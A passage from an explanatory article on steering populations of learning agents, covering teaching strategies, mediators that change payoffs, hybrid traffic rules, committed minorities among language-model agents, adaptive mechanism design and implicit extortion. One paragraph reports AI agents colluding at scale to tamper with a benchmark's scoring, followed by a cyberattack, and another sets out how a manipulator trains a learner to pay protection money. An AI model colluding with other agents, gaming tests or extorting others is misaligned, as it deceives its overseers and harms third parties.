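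A longer memory made the student harder to teach. Tit-for-Tat's next move depends only on the last round, so a student that remembers one round has all it needs to predict the teacher. Under these conditions Q-learning eventually finds the best reply. A student that remembers more rounds has to learn separate values for different histories, even when the differences don't affect the teacher's next move.

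Randomness in the student helps Tit-for-Tat but can hinder a teacher that knows the student's values. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2021) studied teachers that know those values and can set any reward. If such a teacher can also choose the states the student faces, it needs $S(A-1)$ steps on average in the hardest case, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. With four states and two actions, that is four steps.

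Teaching takes longer when the student has to reach each situation through its own moves. In the hardest environments Zhang and colleagues considered, one random move on the way to a distant state wastes the whole attempt. If the state is 10 moves away, a student that departs from its preferred action 10 percent of the time needs about 3 times as many attempts as one that never does, and a student that departs from it 50 percent of the time needs about 1,000 times as many. An embedded teacher has less power than any of these teachers, since it can only choose between the payoffs already in the game's payoff table.

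### Predicting when Tit-for-Tat works

Brafman and Tennenholtz derived a simple formula to predict whether Tit-for-Tat will succeed with other payoffs and discount factors. Suppose that the student currently cooperates with probability $p$ and defects with probability $q = 1-p$, and that these probabilities change slowly. Tit-for-Tat repeats the student's last action, so the teacher also cooperates with probability $p$. If the student cooperates now, it expects $pa + qb$ in this round. In the next round the teacher will cooperate, so the student expects $pa + qc$. Its total over the two rounds is

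$$pa + qb + \gamma(pa + qc)$$

If it defects now, the teacher will defect in the next round, and the total is

$$pc + qd + \gamma(pb + qd)$$

At the start the student is equally likely to do either, so $p = q = 1/2$. Subtracting the second total from the first and doubling the result gives the predictor, which Brafman and Tennenholtz call DIF:

$$\text{DIF} = a + b + \gamma(a+c) - \bigl[c + d + \gamma(b+d)\bigr]$$

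With the payoffs from the experiments, this is $-10 + 42\gamma$. At a discount factor of 0.9 it is 27.8, so Tit-for-Tat should work. At a discount factor of 0, where only the immediate payoff counts, it is −10, which fits Tit-for-Tat's failure with blind Q-learners.

Brafman and Tennenholtz tested the formula on a range of payoff tables and discount factors, with 100 runs of 10,000 rounds each and a falling temperature. When DIF was below 0, almost all cooperation rates were under 20 percent. When it was above 8, most were over 65 percent. Values of DIF between 0 and 8 did not predict the outcome.

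Part of the reason may be that DIF accounts for effects only one round ahead. With the payoffs above, it is positive when the discount factor exceeds 0.24. But a student stuck in mutual defection gains by returning to cooperation only if the discount factor exceeds $7/23$, or about 0.30. Between these two values, DIF indicates that cooperation is better even though such a student does best to keep defecting.

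### When teaching has a cost

In the experiments so far, the teacher's own payoffs did not count. Brafman and Tennenholtz dropped this simplification in a final experiment, in which two agents push a block along a path for 10,000 rounds. Each can push hard or gently. Hard pushes move the block farther, and both agents are better off if at least one pushes hard, but each would rather leave that to the other. The student's payoffs are:

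| | Teacher pushes hard | Teacher pushes gently |
|---|---|---|
| Student pushes hard | 3 | 2 |
| Student pushes gently | 6 | 1 |

The designer wants to move the block as far as possible, so the teacher's hard pushes count as well as the student's. Preemption, in which the teacher always pushes gently, would be enough to make the student push hard, because the student would get 2 for pushing hard and 1 for pushing gently. But if the teacher never pushes hard, at most 10,000 of the 20,000 pushes can be hard. Two learning agents did worse, with 7,618 hard pushes.

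Brafman and Tennenholtz had the teacher push gently for a set number of rounds and then hard for the rest. The student was a blind Q-learner with a learning rate of only 0.001. With a well-chosen switching time, the total rose well above 11,000 and probably came close to 17,000, the top of their graph's scale. They attribute these pushes to the student alone in the graph's caption, but any total above 10,000 must include the teacher's.

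After the switch, the student would gain by pushing gently, which now yields 6 instead of 3. It keeps pushing hard because it has learned to expect poor payoffs from gentle pushes and rarely tries them. When it does, its estimate barely changes because its learning rate is low. If it values a gentle push at 1, it would need about 510 gentle pushes at the new payoff to raise that value to 3. The teacher needs to wait until the student has formed the habit of pushing hard, but waiting longer than that wastes rounds in which the teacher could have pushed hard itself. Brafman and Tennenholtz found that performance changed abruptly near the best switching time.

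This experiment only partly answers an objection that Stone and Kraus raised in *To Teach or not to Teach?* (2010) and that Stone, Kaminka and colleagues repeated in *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (2013). They point out that each combination of actions in the 1996 paper always yields the same payoff, which makes teaching considerably easier, and that the teacher usually loses nothing by teaching. Brafman and Tennenholtz had already listed the lack of uncertainty as one of their model's limits.

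Stone and Kraus built a model in which payoffs are random and the teacher gives up some expected payoff to teach. An old robot collects cans from one of two beaches, always choosing the one with the higher average yield so far. A new robot works alternate shifts and can also reach a third, better beach. Their shared goal is to collect as many cans as possible in total, and each sees what the other brings back. The new robot knows the true average yields and must choose between going to the best beach and demonstrating the better of the old robot's two.

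Suppose three beaches yield 10, 9 and 5 cans on average. The old robot chooses between the last two, and after one visit to each it has recorded 6 cans at the 9-can beach and 7 at the 5-can beach. Each robot has one trip left. If the new robot goes to the 10-can beach, the old one goes to the 5-can beach, and their expected total is 15 cans. If the new robot instead demonstrates the 9-can beach, and has a more than even chance of bringing back over 8 cans, the old robot will probably go there too, and their expected total is more than 16.

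Stone and colleagues computed the best action in 81,600 situations that could arise with up to 15 rounds left, and teaching was best in only 1,300 of them. Stone and Kraus proved that the new robot should never visit the worst beach, and should not teach when the old robot is already about to make the better choice. Having more time left does not always favor teaching, because it also gives the old robot more chances to correct its own mistake. In one example, the new robot should teach with two rounds left, but not with three or four, and should teach again with five or more.

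Stone and colleagues also studied a teammate that moves at the same time as the teacher and chooses the best reply to the teacher's recent actions. Both agents receive the same payoff:

| | Teammate plays 0 | Teammate plays 1 | Teammate plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher plays 0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher plays 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Teacher plays 2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The teacher and its teammate both start by playing 0, and the teacher wants to reach the payoff of 40. If the teammate responds only to the last round, the teacher can switch straight to action 2, which yields 0 once and 40 from then on, or go through action 1 first, which yields 10, then 33, then 40 from then on. Compared with getting 40 in every round, switching straight to action 2 loses 40 points and going through action 1 loses 37, so the teacher should go through action 1. If the teammate responds to the last three rounds,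 each step takes longer, and switching straight to action 2 loses fewer points than going through action 1.

A longer memory also makes the best route harder to compute. An efficient algorithm finds it for a teammate that remembers one round, but none is known for longer memories, where the problem is NP-hard. Stone and colleagues could solve games with 60 actions per agent in 30 seconds on a laptop when the teammate remembered one round, but only games with 4 actions per agent when it remembered five.

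## Steering populations of agents built by different designers

A designer can deter a maximizer by announcing a punishment and having enough agents to carry it out, and can teach a learner over many rounds of play. Brafman and Tennenholtz saw the same method in both cases, in which the designer works out what shapes an uncontrollable agent's view of its own actions and then which of those factors the designer can control.

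In both cases the designer exploits something the uncontrollable agent does not know. A maximizer knows the payoffs but not what the other agents will do, so the designer decides what some of them will do and announces it. A learner does not even know the payoffs, so a teacher can influence what it comes to expect. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe both kinds of influence as punishment and reward. They doubted that designers would find more specific techniques that apply across agents, because agents differ so much in memory, computing power and how they make decisions.

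Brafman and Tennenholtz's techniques all work through agents that take part in the game. But an agent's view of its options also depends on the available actions and the payoffs, and some designers can change these directly.

### Changing the game instead of joining it

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, propose giving this job to a mediator. A mediator, such as the platform that hosts the agents, does not play but can change the rules, the payoffs or the players' information. The players in their model are the companies that deploy the agents, and each company chooses the design that maximizes its expected payoff.

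In one example, two companies' agents negotiate a contract. Company 1 chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. Company 2 chooses between the same two models and also decides whether to give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Better models and the tool cost money but increase the value of the deal. The tool also gives Company 2 more bargaining power. Each cell shows Company 1's payoff first.

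| | Company 1: expensive | Company 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Company 2: expensive, no tool | (3.91, 4.23) | (4.84, 2.24) |
| Company 2: cheap, no tool | (3.41, 4.81) | (4.62, 3.85) |
| Company 2: expensive, tool | (2.82, 4.64) | (4.05, 2.36) |
| Company 2: cheap, tool | (2.51, 5.04) | (3.90, 3.90) |

Whatever the other company does, Company 1 does better with the cheap model, and Company 2 does better with the cheap model and the tool. Each then gets 3.90, for a total of 7.80. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose the cheap model, and the total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table. Company 1 gains 0.72 and Company 2 loses 0.05.

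A small fee would work as well as a ban. When Company 1 uses the cheap model, the tool is worth only 0.05 to Company 2, so any fee above that would stop Company 2 from using it, and the platform would never collect the fee.

A mediator can also promise a payment that it never has to make. Suppose that two companies must choose a format for messages between their agents, either ordinary language or a structured protocol:

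| | Company 2 uses language | Company 2 uses protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 uses language | (5, 3) | (−2, −2) |
| Company 1 uses protocol | (−2, −2) | (3, 5) |

Either choice is an equilibrium with a total of 8 if both companies make it, but they may fail to coordinate. Choosing at random is also an equilibrium, but the companies' choices then differ about half the time and the average total is only 11/6.

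The mediator promises Company 1 a bonus of 6 if it uses language while Company 2 uses the protocol. In that case Company 1 would get 4 instead of −2, more than the 3 it would get by using the protocol. Language is now its best choice whatever Company 2 does. Company 2 can work this out, so it uses language too, and the mediator pays nothing. Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz proved in 2003 that suitable promises can lead players to any equilibrium without the mediator having to pay. As with a threat of punishment, the players have to believe the promise.

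Free promises do not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the version where mutual cooperation yields each agent 2 and cheating a cooperator yields 10, a mediator that could only pay bonuses would have to give each agent at least 8 in every encounter. If it could impose fines, it would only need to threaten a fine above 8, which payoff-maximizing agents would never incur.

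Two other kinds of mediation do not change the payoffs. In the message example, the mediator can toss a coin and recommend the same format to both companies. Each then gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation, since a mismatch yields −2. This would fail in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent does better by cheating no matter what the mediator recommends.

The mediator can also decide what the players learn. Suppose a platform knows how adventurous users want an agent's output to be, and companies want to match this preference but cannot observe it. The platform wants agents to suit users on average but also to differ from one another. It can send each company a recommendation based on the true preference plus a random variation, with the variations cancelling out across companies. Companies follow the recommendations because they have no better information.

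### What the designer needs

These methods require different powers from those of the 1996 designer:

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Punishing agents | Enough reliable agents in the system and a way to recognize deviators |
| Teaching | An agent that meets the learner round after round |
| Ban | Control over the tools or over access to the system |
| Payments and fines | A way to move money and a record of who did what |
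| Recommendations | A channel to every player, and a game in which following the advice pays |
| Information | Knowledge that the players lack |

A commercial platform that already charges for each use of a model can easily adjust its prices. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that open-source and decentralized systems often have no authority to enforce payments, and that companies may find ways around a ban. The 1996 methods are most useful in systems without such an authority, because they require only that the designer control some of the agents.

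Madmon and Tennenholtz also answer two objections. One is that markets often correct themselves and that a badly designed intervention can reduce variety or discourage innovation. They agree that mediation is not always necessary, and call for ways to tell when it is, and for mediators that explain their decisions. The other objection is that mediation can make some players worse off, as the ban does to Company 2. It may also hurt outsiders, such as the company that sells the tool. They suggest requiring that no player end up worse off, penalizing large individual losses, or including the outsiders in the model as players.

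In the contract example, Company 1 could pay Company 2 a little over 0.05 to accept the ban, and both would be better off. This problem doesn't arise in the 1996 model because its agents swap roles, but real companies usually keep theirs.

### Traffic laws for two kinds of driver

Tennenholtz has also studied rules that apply to only some agents. In *Towards Hybrid Traffic Laws for Mixed Flow of Human-Driven Vehicles*, Kraicer, Haddad and colleagues (2025) simulated a road where two lanes merge into one, and one lane is restricted for about 500 meters before the merge. If only buses may use the restricted lane, it stays nearly empty while cars queue beside it. Opening it to all cars with at least three people would help, but the police cannot easily count passengers. Kraicer and colleagues therefore opened it to autonomous cars that meet a passenger minimum, assuming that these cars will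 obey the rule.

They tested fixed minimums and a rule that adjusts the minimum every 60 seconds, raising it when traffic in the lane slows down and lowering it when traffic speeds up. With the lightest of three traffic patterns based on a Tel Aviv highway, the bus lane led to an average delay of 622 seconds per passenger. The other rules gave these delays, in seconds:

| Share of autonomous cars | All autonomous cars allowed | At least three passengers | Adjustable minimum |
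|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 522 | 73 |
| 40% | 814 | 278 | 254 |
| 100% | 1,284 | 75 | 316 |

Letting all autonomous cars into the bus lane fills unused space when there are few of them, but when there are many it causes worse congestion than reserving the lane for buses. The adjustable rule outperformed the reserved bus lane at every share of autonomous cars, though by less in heavy traffic. In the heaviest traffic pattern, it reduced the delay by 22 percent when 10 percent of the cars were autonomous, and by 5 percent when all were.

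This is evidence that a rule for a minority of vehicles can help everyone, but it doesn't show that the minority can change how others behave. The simulated drivers neither maximize a payoff nor learn from one, and the human drivers stay out of the restricted lane under all these rules. Kraicer and colleagues also hope that access to the lane will persuade people to switch to autonomous cars. If it does, the authorities will have to revise the rule as the share of autonomous cars rises.

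### Small groups that change a convention

Controllable agents can also change what others do without punishing anyone, when the others only want to match one another. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two agents each produce a word and both score if the words match. Once everyone uses the same word, the researchers add a committed minority, agents that always use the same alternative word. If the minority is large enough, the whole population switches to its word.

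*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment with 194 people in 10 groups in which the required share of committed members was about 25 percent. It also cites estimates from 3.5 to 40 percent. Among language-model agents, the required share ranges from 2 to 67 percent depending on the model, and it also varies with the word. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), even with no committed agents, those running Llama 3.1 70B abandoned a word they were biased against.

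In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed agents on networks where each meets only its neighbors. They simulated 10,000 agents using tables of how likely each of four models was to choose a word, given its last five encounters, instead of running a language model for each agent. They searched for the smallest share of committed agents that changed the convention in at least half of 200 runs.

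The most uneven network had a few highly connected agents, or hubs. There, the median share was 3 percent when Passaro and colleagues placed the committed agents at the hubs, 16 percent when they placed them at random, and 35 percent when they placed them in the least connected positions. The three placements ranked in the same order in every condition tested.

These agents fit neither of the 1996 models. An expected utility maximizer equally likely to meet any other agent would switch words only if more than half of them used the new one. An agent with a short memory can switch much sooner. If 16 percent of the agents are committed, about 3 percent of agents will by chance have met committed agents in at least three of their last five encounters. Those that switch make the new word more common for everyone else. The agents are not Q-learners either, because their response to a given memory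 never changes. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites the inconsistent behavior of language-model agents in social simulations as a further reason for caution.

A share as low as 3 percent may not be enough to enforce a social law, because a deviator in the prisoner's dilemma gains by cheating whatever the others do, whereas nobody in the naming game gains by keeping the old word once others have switched. Networks also matter for punishment. If a deviator meets only four neighbors, all equally often, and the punisher share must exceed 8/15, at least three of the neighbors must be punishers. A designer who knows the network can place punishing agents at hubs, where each meets many others.

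Passaro and colleagues also describe an incident that conflicts with the assumption that deviators act alone. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark. Their tampering led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Paying learners to cooperate

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, combined the mediator's powers with the teacher's task. Their planning agent watches two learners play and adds a reward or a punishment to each one's payoff. Each learner $i$ has one adjustable number, $\theta_i$, which sets how likely it is to cooperate. After each game it changes that number in the direction that increases its own total payoff:

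$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta_i \nabla_i (V_i + V_i^p)$$

Here $V_i$ is its expected payoff from the game, $V_i^p$ is what it expects from the planner, $\nabla_i$ is the rate of change as $\theta_i$ increases, and $\eta_i$ sets the size of the step. The planner predicts these steps and adjusts its payments to increase the learners' combined payoff from the game, $V$, after they have taken them:

$$V(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx V(\theta) + \sum_i \Delta\theta_i \nabla_i V$$

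Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. After 4,000 games, the probability of mutual cooperation was 0.004 percent without the planner and 98.7 percent with it. When the planner had to estimate payoffs from play instead of calculating them exactly, the probability fell to 61.3 percent and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31.

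When Baumann and colleagues switched off the planner and ran another 4,000 games, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48 percent. In a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but each player risks being left to cooperate alone, cooperation stayed at 99.6 percent. A temporary planner can therefore move learners to a better equilibrium, but it has to stay if the intended outcome is not an equilibrium.

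Maintaining cooperation, however, takes little intervention. At first the planner rewarded the learners for cooperating. Once they usually cooperated, it stopped rewarding them and punished the rare defections instead, so the amount it added to or took from their payoffs shrank toward zero.

A few weeks after finishing the paper, Baumann argued in the post *Mechanism design for AI* that such systems could reduce the risk of escalating conflicts between future AI agents. Baumann compared them to the police and suggested "policing AIs" that would stop other agents from doing harm.

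### Protection money

The method the planner uses to train a learner to cooperate works for any behavior, including behavior that benefits only the planner, such as paying it protection money.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described this pattern earlier in 2018, in *Implicit extortion*. In implicit extortion, a manipulator harms the target whenever the target fails to comply, rather than making a threat as an extortionist normally would. The target learns to comply without recognizing a demand.

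In Christiano's example, a manipulator requests \$100 a day and launches a cyberattack whenever the target does not pay. Each attack costs the manipulator \$500 and the target \$150, so a learner finds that paying is cheaper. If the learner still refuses one time in ten to explore, then over ten days the manipulator collects \$900, spends \$500 on one attack and keeps \$400. The scheme is profitable as long as the learner refuses less than one time in six.

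Punishment is expensive at the start, when the target rarely pays. The manipulator can therefore begin with rewards, for instance by sending back \$20 for every \$10 it receives, and switch to punishment once the target pays habitually. Baumann's planner also switched from rewards to punishment.

Maximizers are also vulnerable to extortion by the designer. In the prisoner's dilemma where obeying the law yields 2, suppose that 60 of the 100 agents a deviator may meet are punishing agents. Cheating then yields $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 5 = 1$, so a maximizer would pay the designer almost 1 per encounter if refusal were treated as a violation. With only 54 punishing agents, the designer could demand at most 0.1. Every punishing agent beyond the number needed to enforce the law increases the amount the designer could extort.

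One defense is to recognize extortion and refuse to give in. People often do this out of spite, or because they expect that giving in once will invite more demands. A simple learner cannot, because the harm from being known as an agent that gives in appears too slowly for the learner to connect the two. Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, is more optimistic, arguing that a target that detects the manipulation can protect itself, so only a very capable manipulator could succeed without being noticed. But manipulation can be hard to detect. A company that receives many complaints whenever it changes its product may be unable to tell whether its customers are unhappy or a rival is organizing a smear campaign.

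Refusing to give in to any pressure would also protect an agent from extortion, but it would make the agent immune to legitimate punishment. Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, suggest building agents that have transparent intentions and are easy for others to reward and punish, but those features would help an extortionist as much as a police force.

Christiano expected implicit extortion to waste resources without changing the balance of power, since every agent can practice it. A commenter on his post objected that agents able to plan far ahead would gain at the expense of those that cannot. This seems right for a mixed population of simple learners and planners, since only the planners can use it deliberately.

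### Who may punish, and for what

One way to distinguish enforcement from extortion is to ask whether an agent benefits from being known to give in. Under the social law in the prisoner's dilemma, agents do benefit, because those that respond to punishment get 2 each, while those that ignore it end up with −5 each. A victim of extortion does not, because a reputation for paying attracts more extortionists.

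The test is less clear when one party does both. An agent that obeys the law and pays the designer 1 per encounter keeps 1, which is worse than 2 but much better than −5. The payoffs alone do not show whether the payment is a reasonable tax for enforcement or an abuse of power; that depends on what the agents or their owners have agreed to.

Such an agreement would have to state who may punish, for which actions and how severely. In the warehouse, the owner could publish these terms and make accepting them a condition of entry. Other designers could then check whether their robots would do better inside than outside, and keep them out if the owner demanded too much. Shoham and Tennenholtz's 1997 model requires unanimous acceptance, which is a stricter safeguard. Under that rule, no one could force others to pay protection money, but a single holdout could also block a law that would benefit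 everyone.

An open network has no owner who controls entry, and agents may be unable to leave. A planner with the power to punish would then act much like a legislature. People would have to agree on its goals and limits as they do on laws, and better training methods would not make that agreement easier to reach.
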